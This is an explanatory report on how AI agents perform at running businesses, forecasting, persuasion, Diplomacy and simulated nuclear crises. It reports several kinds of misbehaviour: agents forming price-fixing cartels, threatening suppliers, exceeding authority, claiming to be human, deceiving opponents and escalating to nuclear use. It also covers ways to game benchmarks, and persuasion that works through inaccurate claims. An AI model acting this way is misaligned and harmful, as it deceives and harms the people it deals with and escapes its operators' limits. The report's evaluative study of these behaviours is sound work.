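Each model had five runs. For comparison, one person with no prior knowledge of the task did it for five hours through a chat interface. The table shows some of the results.

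| | Average net worth ($) | Net worth in worst run ($) | Average units sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2,218 | 476 | 1,560 |
| o3-mini | 907 | 369 | 831 |
| Human (one run) | 844 | 844 | 344 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 594 | 439 | 375 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 373 | 264 | 23 |
| GPT-4o | 335 | 266 | 258 |

Sonnet's average was more than twice the human score, but in its worst run it sold nothing. Backlund and Petersson expect people to be much more consistent. They may be right, but they had only one human run, which can't show how much people vary. Their evidence is that participant's opinion that bankruptcy would have been very unlikely.

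The bad runs usually began with the same mistake. A wholesaler's email gave a delivery date, and the agent told its helper to fill the machine on the morning of that date, before the goods had arrived. The helper reported an error. Waiting a few hours would have solved the problem, but Sonnet treated the business as failed, announced its closure and reported the $2 daily fee to the FBI as a cybercrime. Haiku accused a supplier of keeping its money and threatened legal action, with deadlines that shrank from 30 days to one second. In its worst run, o3-mini made the same mistake about a delivery and later spent about 1,300 messages describing its actions instead of calling the tools.

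### Newer simulations

Vending-Bench 2 lasts a simulated year and adds dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who want refunds. The score is the agent's bank balance at the end of the year, averaged over five runs, according to *Vending-Bench 2* by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000, though this is not a measured human baseline. Epoch AI says that even the top models make only a small fraction of that amount.

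The agent also has to pay for the tokens it generates. *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, an online summary, gives the price as $100 per million output tokens and the length of a run as 60 to 100 million tokens. That would come to between $6,000 and $10,000 a year, a large expense for a vending machine business.

Newer models have not always done better. ZenML's *Real-World AI Agent Deployment and Long-Horizon Behavioral Evaluation* ranks Claude Opus 4.7 first. Distill Intelligence, a site that collects news about AI companies, reports that Claude Fable 5 underperformed and formed price-fixing cartels in most of its runs. A cartel needs other sellers, so these runs were presumably in the Arena version, where several competing agents run one machine each.

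Other researchers built simulations of larger businesses in 2026. *AutoVend* lists the following:

| Benchmark | Simulated business |
|---|---|
| Merchant-Bench and StoreBench | One online shop |
| Business Arena | One shop that sells across borders |
| E-Commerce Bench | Up to four online shops that share a warehouse |
| RetailBench | One supermarket |

AutoVend has perhaps the strongest design for testing management. It records how well an agent handles each part of the work at individual vending sites, and compares performance at different scales and over time. A tester could see whether an agent that runs one site well starts to neglect some sites when it has more to run. Business Arena's strength is that it traces gains and losses to particular actions. All these benchmarks are about selling goods, which is very different from deciding whether to order a ship.

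### Why simulated profits can mislead

An agent can make money in a simulation by learning how the simulator works. Suppose a drink costs $1 wholesale, and the agent sells ten a day at $2 and eight at $2.20. If the simulator's demand formula is a straight line, sales will reach zero at $3, and the most profitable price is $2, halfway between $1 and $3. The agent needs only those two observations to find the best price for the whole run. Real demand follows no fixed formula, and a rival's new vending machine could change it overnight.

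The suppliers in the original Vending-Bench are also a weakness, since they are played by GPT-4o, and arguments that would not persuade a real wholesaler may work on it. The end date in Vending-Bench 2 is another weakness. Only the money in the bank counts, so an agent could raise its score by letting its stock run out in the last weeks of the year, which would leave a real owner with an empty machine in January. A cartel can also be profitable in a simulation that has no competition authority, but in real life it could lead to a large fine.

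Some of what looks like exploitation is ordinary business skill. Sonnet noticed that it sold more at weekends, a pattern that Backlund and Petersson had built in, but a good shopkeeper would look for such patterns too. To tell the two apart, testers could change the demand formula, or the model that plays the suppliers, between runs. If an agent's profits hold up, it has probably learned something more general.

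Models may also recognise that they are in a simulation and behave differently because of it. ZenML reports that Andon Labs now makes "digital clones", which copy the state of a real business into a simulation. Testers can run a clone many times, but they still have to simulate what the customers do next.

### Project Vend

The customers in Vending-Bench follow a formula and cannot bargain. In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs set up a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, where customers could message the shopkeeper and try to influence its decisions. The shopkeeper was Claudius, an agent running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Willison's *Project Vend* quotes its instructions, which told it to make a profit by stocking popular products from wholesalers and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

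Claudius, the AI agent running the business, lost money in this first phase. Anthropic's report on the phase, *Project Vend*, says the company "would not hire Claudius". The agent was good at finding suppliers of unusual products, but staff talked it into selling goods, especially tungsten cubes, at a substantial loss. At one point it also claimed to be a human in a blue blazer.

Anthropic's report on the second phase of *Project Vend* (2025) describes a much better business. Anthropic switched Claudius to Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5, and rewrote its instructions. Claudius could now see what it had paid for each item, keep customer records, compare prices in a web browser and collect payment before ordering. It also had to check prices and delivery times before answering a request, which Anthropic considers one of the most useful changes. Weeks with a negative profit margin largely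 disappeared, and the business expanded to New York and London.

Another addition, an AI chief executive called Seymour Cash, was less successful. Discounts fell by about 80 per cent after it arrived, but it tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits. When Claudius asked for lenient treatment of a customer, Cash agreed about eight times as often as it refused. The two agents sometimes chatted all night about "eternal transcendence". Anthropic points out that they ran on the same model and so shared many blind spots. Human managers often catch mistakes because they see a problem differently from their employees.

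Anthropic suspects that many of the remaining mistakes came from training models to be helpful. Both agents were ready to sign a contract to buy onions in January at a fixed price, until an employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. After a report of shoplifting, Claudius offered an employee a security job without the authority to do so, at $10 an hour, which is below California's minimum wage. *Wall Street Journal* reporters also tested the system in their newsroom, where it gave away a PlayStation and ordered a live fish, according to Accounting Today's *An AI agent takes over a store and orders too many candles*.

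People did a lot of the work throughout. Claudius had to check with a person before paying for its purchases, and people delivered the goods, stacked the shelves and resolved the agents' problems with customers. By August 2025, Andon Labs had seven machines in various offices. According to the company's *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), its agents made all the business decisions there and could pay the company a fee for help with orders and restocking.

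### The shop in San Francisco

In April 2026 Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a boutique run by an AI agent called Luna. The company signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month, gave Luna $100,000 and a bank card, and told it to make a profit. According to *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026), Luna runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and chose the brand, stock, prices, opening hours and staff.

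The shop had lost about $13,000 by late April. After four months it was down $62,000, according to Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000*, which summarises a *New York Times* report. In September, screens in the shop showed that $60,000 of the original $100,000 remained, implying a smaller loss of $40,000, according to a visitor from the news site SFGATE quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). The $62,000 and $40,000 figures may treat rent, stock or fitting-out costs differently.

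Four months' rent comes to $30,000, so if the $62,000 includes rent, almost half of the loss comes from a lease that Andon Labs signed. Luna's decisions affected much of the rest:

- Luna bought stock that few people wanted. The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026) describes candles of every kind, two boxes of an imitation Connect Four game and no price tags.
- It ordered 1,000 toilet-seat covers for the staff bathroom and then listed them as merchandise, as NDTV's *Meet Luna, An AI Bot Running Boutique Store With 2 Human Employees* reports. It also failed to schedule any staff, which closed the shop for three days.
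- It approved every request for time off, including some at short notice that left nobody to open the shop. Employees were late 27 times, and Luna told them not to worry.

The staffing mistakes probably cost little. Luna estimated that the shop needed about $500 a day to break even, according to bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, a Ukrainian summary of a Bloomberg report. Even at that rate, three closed days would have cost only $1,500 in sales. A lack of customers did more damage. SFGATE's reporter found the shop empty on a sunny weekday afternoon and wrote that its revenue lagged far behind the cost of running the AI.

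Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), a Chinese commentary, also attributes the loss to unpaid rent. This is odd, because paying rent late only delays the cost unless the landlord charges a penalty.

Luna's break-even estimate may have been a mistake. If the $500 refers to sales and half of it pays for the stock, the remaining $250 would just cover the rent and leave nothing for wages. Luna also predicted a profit within three months. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reported soon after the opening that the founders thought this unlikely, and the store did not make a profit in that time.

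Luna had more human help than its title of manager suggests. Andon Labs signed the lease, helped with permits and other legal matters, and formally employs the staff. One clerk told the magazine *IEEE Spectrum*, "It's almost like I'm running the store". He sometimes ignored Luna's instructions, for example when following them would have left the sales floor unattended.

The trial has no human comparison. A person with the same lease and budget might also have lost money in the first four months. SFist's *New Boutique in SF’s Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026) reports that the founders told Business Insider at the start that they did not expect the shop to be lucrative. Publicity also complicates any comparison. *On Running a Real Business*, written in Luna's voice after 13 days, acknowledges that some customers came out of curiosity about the AI.

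Andon Labs' café in Stockholm has not done well either. ZenML reports that Google's Gemini lost $6,000 there before a GPT model replaced it. In November the café had fewer than ten purchases on most days, and on many days the agent's token costs matched or exceeded its revenue, according to *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026). Poor results have therefore occurred with more than one model and in more than one city, though the same company set up both businesses.

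### A business plan from one request

In November 2026, Ethan Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship, asked a newer model, Claude Fable 5.2, to launch a business that would make him at least $20,000 in a year and take no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. He describes the request in his newsletter, One Useful Thing.

Fable considered 22 ideas and chose Prebid Brief, a service that would tell equipment sales representatives about park and water projects before they went out to bid. It read the public agendas of 201 city and county governments to produce the first issues. It also compiled files on what equipment cities own, how old it is and what they paid for it, and wrote a marketing plan with proposed prices. It had begun to schedule regular tasks and had asked for permission to send public-records requests when Mollick told it to make only a demonstration.

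Mollick would have been impressed to get this plan from a team of MBA students. Fable put the chance of success at 20 to 40 per cent, a more cautious forecast than Luna's. But nobody has tested the plan on customers. Mollick stopped because he worried that the business would take people's money without giving them anything worthwhile in return, and some of the infrastructure it relied on did not exist yet.

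The target is modest, since 17 subscribers paying a hypothetical $100 a month would meet it if they stayed all year. It is unknown whether Fable could find and keep them, notice when a council changed the format of its agendas, and deal with a complaint about a missed project. Mollick thinks he could make a real attempt at the business with a few hours of human work a week. Three hours a week would be 156 hours a year, compared with the four hours he had offered. His wider verdict on the model, "Jagged AGI", is consistent with gaps like this.

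### Poor judgement, lost memory or missing tools

When an AI-run business fails, the agent may have judged the situation badly, lost track of information it had earlier, or lacked the tools or authority to act. Each problem has a different remedy, so it is worth finding out which one caused the failure. The table shows what a tester could do.

| Explanation | What to change | Result that would support it |
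|---|---|---|
| Poor judgement | Show the agent all the relevant facts and rules just before it decides | It still decides badly |
| Lost memory | Do the same, without hinting at the answer | Its decision improves |
| Missing tools or authority | Record what the agent wants to do, then give it the means | The plan stays the same and the results improve |

Luna's first dismissal shows how hard it is to separate the AI's contribution from the human one afterwards. The employee had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier but lost track of it. Andon Labs eventually told Luna to search its memory for the rules and assess whether the worker was still a good fit. Luna then recommended dismissal, and people at the company reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

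Luna changed its decision after finding the policy, which suggests a memory failure, but the question about whether the worker was a good fit was also a strong hint. Luna had already spent months responding to the lateness with warnings and extra training, and Petersson thought a human boss would probably have acted much sooner. Showing Luna the policy every morning without asking about the employee would have been a better test of whether memory was the problem.

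For Vending-Bench, Backlund and Petersson argue that memory limits do not explain the breakdowns. They found almost no correlation (0.167) between the day an agent's 30,000-token memory filled up and the day it stopped selling. This is good evidence that longer input does not cause the failures, but weaker evidence against forgetting, because seven of the nine models stopped selling, on average, after the memory was full and older messages had started to drop out. A better argument is that GPT-4o mini did worse with a larger memory. The mistake about deliveries also suggests a failure of judgement, because the agents had an email with the expected date and misinterpreted it.

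Project Vend provides the best evidence that missing tools caused some failures. Claudius made fewer sales at a loss after it was given access to what each item had cost. However, Anthropic changed the model, the instructions and the tools during the same period, and staff were getting tired of pressing for discounts, so it is impossible to say how much the tools contributed. Missing tools don't explain the onion contract, because Claudius and Cash could have looked up the law but neither tried to.

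Some mistakes fit none of the three explanations. One was an error of perception, in which Luna repeatedly mistook an electrical cover in the floor for a loose coaster and asked a clerk to remove it.

Digital clones could make these comparisons much cleaner. Andon Labs could copy the shop as it was one morning, simulate the following month many times, and change only the agent's memory, tools or underlying model. It could also put a human manager in charge of some copies to provide the comparison that the Union Street shop lacks.

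## Predicting, persuading and negotiating with people

A shop's profits depend on many skills and on other factors such as rent, so they don't measure any one skill well. Other researchers test the skills separately. AI systems have competed against strong human forecasters and persuaders, and have played games that involve alliances and threats, mostly against each other. The results are relevant to predicting and influencing people, which are two parts of the LessWrong definition of a strategically superhuman agent.

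### How to score a forecast

A common measure of forecasting is the Brier score, (f − o)², where f is the probability the forecaster gave and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better.

Suppose an analyst at the ferry company gives an 80 per cent chance that the rival will cut its fares, which it does, and a 30 per cent chance of a strike, which does not happen. The two scores are

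(0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 and (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09,

and the average is 0.065. Someone who answered 50 per cent both times would score 0.25. A bolder colleague who said 99 and 70 per cent would average 0.245, hardly better, because the formula punishes large errors heavily. It also gives forecasters no reason to exaggerate. If the analyst really believes that the fare cut has an 80 per cent chance, she can expect a score of 0.16 by saying so and 0.20 by claiming to be certain.

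A forecasting score means little if the answers were in the model's training data. To avoid this, earlier tests used past events that fell after the training data supposedly ended. Karger, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *ForecastBench*, point out that these cut-off dates are only estimates, that later stages of training can add newer information, and that some questions become useless with each new model, because its training data is more recent. Their benchmark uses only questions about events that are still in the future when the system answers.

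### ForecastBench and the superforecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which releases a new set of questions every two weeks. Some come from prediction markets and forecasting sites. Software uses public data to generate the rest, such as whether the number of protests in Niger will rise by at least 10 per cent by a certain date.

The human baseline dates from 2024, when Karger and colleagues recruited 39 superforecasters, people with an excellent record in forecasting tournaments, to spend nine days on 200 questions. Halfway through, they began to see and discuss one another's forecasts. A separate group of 500 members of the public completed a one-hour survey. The median superforecast had a Brier score of 0.096, where lower is better, and the median public forecast scored 0.121. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 0.122 when it could see the crowd's forecasts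 on the market questions. No model scored better than 0.136 without them.

By October 2025 the public's median forecast had dropped from second place to 22nd, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, searches for recent information and combines forecasts from several models. It was also the first named system to rank above the superforecasters on market questions, which often concern one-off events for which past frequencies are less helpful.

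"Indistinguishable" is a weaker claim than "equal". The comparison is also seriously flawed because the superforecasters have made no new forecasts for the benchmark since 2024, so the institute has to estimate how they would have done on questions they never saw. In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment objects to measuring improving AI against this fixed baseline. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the result, but the institute also accepts that the estimate becomes less reliable with time. The institute planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026.

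It is hard to tell from ForecastBench scores how much of the narrowing gap between superforecasters and AI systems came from better AI and how much from revised estimates. The benchmark now converts a Brier score B into (1 − √B) × 100, so that higher is better. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* reports that around March 2026 the superforecasters led the nearest AI system on market questions by 80.3 to 75.8, or 0.039 to 0.059 in Brier scores. *The copier line* reports that by August the superforecasters' score had fallen to 75.6, even though they had made no new forecasts. It also notes that the overall human score gives 57 resolved market questions the same weight as 521 dataset questions.

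Another objection is that the test is too hard on AI. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* thought it unfair to compare a single model with the median of a crowd, since combining forecasts cancels out some individual errors. The objection applies less to Cassi's system, which also combines models. A broader limitation is that some questions have little to do with strategy. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) gives the example of questions about chess players' ratings.

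### Live contests between bots and people

The forecasting site Metaculus avoids the problem of old human forecasts by asking people and bots the same questions in the same season. It compares the median forecast of ten professionals, for most questions, with that of the ten best bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the bot team's average score per question, where zero means the two teams did equally well.

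| Season | Bot team's score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The professionals' lead in the last two seasons could easily have been due to chance. Individually, they did better than the team scores suggest. Metaculus reports that nine of the ten finished above every bot in the spring, and four did in the summer. Pooling forecasts seems to have helped the bots. In the spring, the best single bot scored −4.51 against the professionals, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. But adding weak bots makes a team worse, and all 274 of the summer's bots together scored −12.08.

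The most publicised result came from a different contest, the Metaculus Cup, in which hundreds of entrants forecast events over four months. On 5 September 2026 an AI system won it for the first time. Other AI systems came second and fifth, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. The questions included the price of oil and whether any American state or EU country would restrict data centres. Jeffrey Liang, a Texan working alone, built the winner in under 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars, and beat four start-ups that had raised more than $15 million between them.

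The Cup is weaker evidence than the contest with the professionals because anyone can enter, and entrants are not necessarily the world's best forecasters. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with one of the competing start-ups, calls such placings "more like exhibition results". He thinks AI's great advantage is that it can do a week of human research in half an hour. One agent read election results in Amharic for one question and monitored Vatican newsletters for another. But he finds that AI forecasters are sometimes overconfident and miss connections that other forecasters would make.

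### Persuasion against debaters and canvassers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade. Researchers from the UK government's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford released the preprint in June 2026 and later extended it with a follow-up survey. In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, exchanged messages for about 14 minutes with a person or an AI model, without knowing which, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI model about a neutral topic.

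The human persuaders ranged from random members of the public to debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. Four of the debaters were world champions. The debaters chose the policy positions, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Number | Shift in opinion, compared with control (points) | AI's lead (points) |
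|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. The coaching may have helped a little, but the improvement was not statistically significant.

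AI seems to have won mainly by writing more. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited AI to roughly human length and speed, it tied with the coached debaters. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted its effect better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants mostly couldn't spot the inaccurate ones. Speed is an advantage in a campaign by text message, but it would be less useful in a negotiation where the other side has a week to check each claim with a lawyer.

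In the fourth experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 competed against 18 canvassers from a fundraising firm that had collected more than £800,000 for Save the Children. After the conversation, participants could give the charity any part of a real £1 bonus. Compared with the neutral chat, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and Claude raised it by 21.3 pence.

The stake was only a pound, and the canvassers had to type, which may not be how they usually raise money. Participants were paid volunteers talking to strangers. Hackenburg and colleagues accept that a friend, a doctor, or an experienced politician, salesperson or negotiator might be more persuasive than the people they tested. Five to ten months later, AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of the human persuaders was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable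 effect on a new donation decision after about four and a half months.

### Diplomacy

The board game Diplomacy tests a skill closer to keeping an ally for years than to the easier task of changing a stranger's mind once. Seven players each control a European power before the First World War. Each turn they talk in private, then write their orders in secret and reveal them together. All armies and fleets are equally strong, so an attack usually needs support from another unit, often an ally's. Because nothing enforces promises, a player has to predict who will keep their word, earn enough trust to get help, and judge when breaking a promise is worth the damage to their reputation.

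Meta's Cicero, announced in 2022, was the first AI system to play the full game of Diplomacy well against people. It joined a language model to a separate planning program that predicted the other players' moves and chose its own. In 40 anonymous online games, it scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10 per cent of participants who played more than one game. Meta had trained Cicero specifically for Diplomacy, so the result showed little about general ability. Researchers still use Meta's Diplomacy data. *Should I Trust You?* (2025), for example, uses a Meta collection of 40,000 games to test a method of detecting deceptive offers.

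General-purpose models negotiated poorly at first. In *SPIN-Bench* (2025), OpenAI's o1 planned well when players couldn't exchange messages but controlled much less territory when they could. The models mostly proposed deals that helped both sides, and often kept to simple patterns of communication instead of changing strategy after a betrayal.

o1 dates from 2024. In the summer of 2025, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025), in *Democratizing Diplomacy*, presented a harness that describes the board clearly enough for a fairly small model to finish games without special training. Larger models played best. A ranking of models against one another does not show how any of them would do against people, though. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025) comes closer to this question by using a language model to classify players' messages, such as reassurance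 or discussion of a move, and relating the tactics to success.

### Simulated nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers. Each pair of models met six times, and each model also played a copy of itself, for 21 games and 329 turns in total. On every turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's next action, announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the simulation replaced a choice with a more aggressive one to imitate an accident, and only the affected model knew of the change.

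Claude won eight of its 12 games against other models, GPT-5.2 won six and Gemini four. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games without a deadline but won six of the eight with one. Against Claude, it lost all three games without a deadline and won all three with one. If those two models were evenly matched in every game, such a reversal would happen by chance about 3 per cent of the time (2 × 0.5⁶). This suggests that deadlines mattered, but Payne could have noticed a pattern in any of several pairs of models, and the games with deadlines also had different scenarios.

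The models deceived one another. At low levels of conflict, Claude's actions matched its announcements 84 per cent of the time, which made it look reliable, but once the conflict turned nuclear it usually went further than it had announced. The models also predicted each other fairly well until an opponent's behaviour changed. In one game, Claude was close to victory with a turn or so left and took GPT-5.2's restraint as a sign of weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic nuclear strike and won.

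No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing. At least one side made nuclear threats in every game, and threats more often led to escalation than to compliance. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86 per cent of its games, Gemini in 79 per cent and GPT-5.2 in 64 per cent. A strategist who never concedes lacks an important option, because a small concession can be the least damaging way to end a crisis. The models may have behaved this way because no lives were at stake. The game may also have rewarded aggression, since every contest ended with a winner.

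Payne's study had no human players, so it cannot show whether people would have done better under the same rules. He cites an earlier comparison by Lamparth and colleagues (2024), which found language models significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) has since extended this kind of testing to proliferation and arms control.

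### Whether the parts add up to strategy

A forecaster can be accurate without having to decide anything. Suppose a fare cut would earn the ferry company $2 million if the rival does not match it and lose $1 million if it does, while extra sailings would earn $300,000 either way. If p is the chance that the rival matches the cut, the cut earns an average of 2 − 3p million dollars, so it is the better choice only when p is below about 57 per cent. Raising the forecast from 10 to 50 per cent therefore does not change the decision, but raising it from 50 to 60 per cent does. An average Brier score gives errors of the same size the same weight, whether or not they change the decision.

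The company also needs a conditional forecast, which is the chance that its rival will lower prices if the company cuts fares, rather than just the overall chance that the rival will lower them this year. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested conditional questions about a year earlier and found AI systems significantly worse at them. Experts there expected gradual improvement but thought in November 2026 that AI was still behind the top superforecasters. Even a good conditional forecast may not show cause and effect, because fare cuts might usually precede price wars only because companies cut fares when a war is already coming.

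Betting turns forecasts directly into decisions. The Hindustan Times reports that one of the developers behind the start-up Preseen turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi. That is nearly 16 doublings, or about one every two weeks, compared with the monthly doubling imagined earlier for the agent on a laptop. But the return was the sixth-best in Kalshi's history, so it is far from typical, and it is unclear how much of the work AI did. Bettors also don't need anyone's cooperation, and small bets are easier to place than large ones.

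The Oxford experiments gave persuaders their goal and measured success by the change in one number. In a negotiation, the ferry company has to decide what it wants from the union and what it could give up. The company may do better not to make a weak argument if the union will remember it next year. Games such as Diplomacy also require these choices, but their rules fix the players, the legal moves and what counts as winning, whereas a real rival can sell its ships, sue or lobby for a new law.

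A test that combined prediction, persuasion and decisions could put AI agents and human teams in charge of competing ferry companies:

1. Owners give each side a vague goal and answer questions about it.
2. Before each major decision, each side records how it expects the rival, the union and the regulator to respond to every option it is considering.
3. Each side negotiates with people who are paid to pursue the union's or the regulator's interests.
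4. Each side acts and lives with the results over several simulated years. The organisers change at least one important rule without warning.

Testers could score the forecasts, the deals and the final position separately. To check forecasts about a rejected option, they could restart the game from a saved copy with new human players who do not know what happened the first time. The difficulty is that they would need about 200 games to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that an agent wins 60 per cent of its games.

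Payne's simulation is the closest existing test, because a model has to forecast, signal and act on every turn, and its reputation carries over from one turn to the next. The simulation leaves out human opponents, proper negotiation and uncertainty about the goal. Cicero negotiated with people, but only within the rules of one game.

### How good the human opponents were

None of these comparisons used the best human groups at strategy. The superforecasters came closest to a real group, since they discussed the questions, but an average of only eight people answered each one. The ten Metaculus professionals were a team mainly in that Metaculus combined their forecasts. An intelligence agency, by contrast, has secret sources and specialists who can work on one question for months. The same Hindustan Times article quotes a forecaster at the start-up Mantic who thinks human judgement still has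 an edge when forecasting over periods of years, though AI forecasters have not existed long enough for a rigorous test.

The debaters and canvassers worked alone, whereas a political campaign can test its messages, send a messenger the voter already trusts, and offer something in return for support. Similarly, Cicero's opponents were individual players in an online league, not an organization like a foreign ministry, which has decades of experience with the same countries.

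Human groups can also use AI. The persuasion experiments blocked copying and pasting to keep AI-generated text out of the conversations, which makes sense when comparing people with machines. The LessWrong definition uses a different benchmark, the best human groups, and they will use whatever tools help them. The forecaster at Mantic already treats his company's AI as another professional on the team.

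## The Einstein test and the joining of distant ideas

Forecasting tests give participants the question, and persuasion experiments give them the position to argue for. A strategist often has to find the question too, by noticing that two facts from different places are connected. Such distant connections can occur within one long problem, like the link between the rival's berth lease and its ship's refit in the ferry example, or across fields whose researchers do not read one another's work.

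### Fish oil and Raynaud's disease

In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson published the classic example of joining ideas from different fields. People with Raynaud's disease have attacks in which the blood vessels in their fingers and toes narrow, usually in the cold. Medical papers reported that these patients often had unusually viscous blood, and papers on diet reported that fish oil made blood less viscous. The two groups of papers almost never cited each other, and Swanson found none that suggested fish oil for Raynaud's, so he suggested it himself. In 1989 a controlled trial with 32 patients found that fish oil helped people with the primary form of the disease tolerate cold, but not those whose symptoms came from another illness.

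A system that made this connection unaided would have to do three things:

- retrieve papers from both fields, without knowing beforehand that the second one matters;
- notice that fish oil lowers something that is too high in Raynaud's patients;
- check that nobody has already proposed the link, that it makes medical sense, and finally that it works in patients.

Noticing is hard because there are so many candidates. If fish oil had 30 known effects and each was relevant to 100 illnesses, there would be 3,000 possible links, most of them useless or already known. Many plausible links would also fail the check. If thick blood were only a by-product of Raynaud's, for instance, thinning it would not prevent attacks.

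Swanson's example is now useless for testing a language model, because the training data contains his answer.

### Scattered facts in long documents

Testers can hide the information a model must connect inside one long text. *NoLiMa* (Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues, 2025) uses questions that share almost no words with the sentence that answers them. The text might mention that a character lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question is which character has been to Dresden. OpenAI's GPT-4o answered 99.3 per cent of such questions correctly in short texts but 69.7 per cent in texts of 32,000 tokens. The benchmark *LongBench v2* has 503 multiple-choice questions on documents of up to two million words. Human experts with a 15-minute limit scored 53.7 per cent, and OpenAI's o1-preview scored 57.7 per cent.

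These scores are too old to indicate how the models of 2026 perform, but the problem may remain. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*, which draws on an April interview with Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, lists difficulty connecting details across long tasks among the remaining weaknesses.

Both benchmarks are also easier than the ferry company's problem. The Dresden question requires one fact from the text and one from general knowledge, and a multiple-choice question lists the right answer among the wrong ones. A tester who asks when the rival's lease ends and when its largest ship goes in for a refit has already made the connection, so a better question would be when the rival will be weakest. METR's time horizons don't isolate the ability to connect distant ideas either, since a task can take a person a week without requiring it.

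### General relativity from the knowledge of 1911

Hassabis has proposed a much harder test across the whole of physics. He would train an AI system only on knowledge available up to 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, as Einstein did in 1915. "If that is possible, that would be AGI," he said in February 2026, as translated in The Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO*. According to heise online's *Google DeepMind CEO*, he wants AI to come up with groundbreaking conjectures of its own, not just solve existing ones.

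Passing the Einstein test would not be enough to meet Hassabis's definition of AGI, which The Free Press Journal (2026) gives as the full range of human cognitive abilities. A system could be brilliant at physics but unable to negotiate. Failing would not show that a system is below human level either, because almost all people would fail. DeepMind's cognitive framework sets a much more ordinary standard.

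One attraction of general relativity is that testers can check the answer with numbers. By the 1880s astronomers knew that the point where Mercury comes closest to the Sun moves by about 43 arcseconds per century more than Newton's theory predicts (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). In general relativity, the extra movement per orbit is

Δφ = 6πGM / (c²a(1 − e²)),

where G is the gravitational constant, M is the Sun's mass, c is the speed of light, a is half the length of the orbit and e measures how far it departs from a circle. For Mercury this gives 5.02 × 10⁻⁷ radians. Mercury completes about 415 orbits in a century, so the total is 2.08 × 10⁻⁴ radians, or 43 arcseconds. A system that reached this formula from general principles, without adjusting the theory to fit Mercury, would have done something very hard to fake.

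The 1911 cut-off makes the test easier than it sounds. Einstein published special relativity in 1905, and in 1907 he introduced the equivalence principle, which says that gravity and acceleration are indistinguishable over a small region. Many people would call that principle the creative leap, and a system with the literature of 1911 could simply read it. This matters because Zahavy (2026), of Google DeepMind, argues in *LLMs can’t jump* that language models cannot invent new explanatory hypotheses. Zahavy nevertheless thinks a language model could probably derive general relativity from Einstein's assumptions, according to The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions but world models might*. An earlier cut-off would test the leap itself, but leave even less text for training.

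The wording of the prompt could also give too much away. Asking the system to reconcile gravity with special relativity identifies the right problem for it, and any mention of curved space gives away most of the solution. With no guidance, the system would have no particular reason to work on gravity. A compromise would be to give it a long list of the puzzles that physicists were discussing in 1911 and let it choose.

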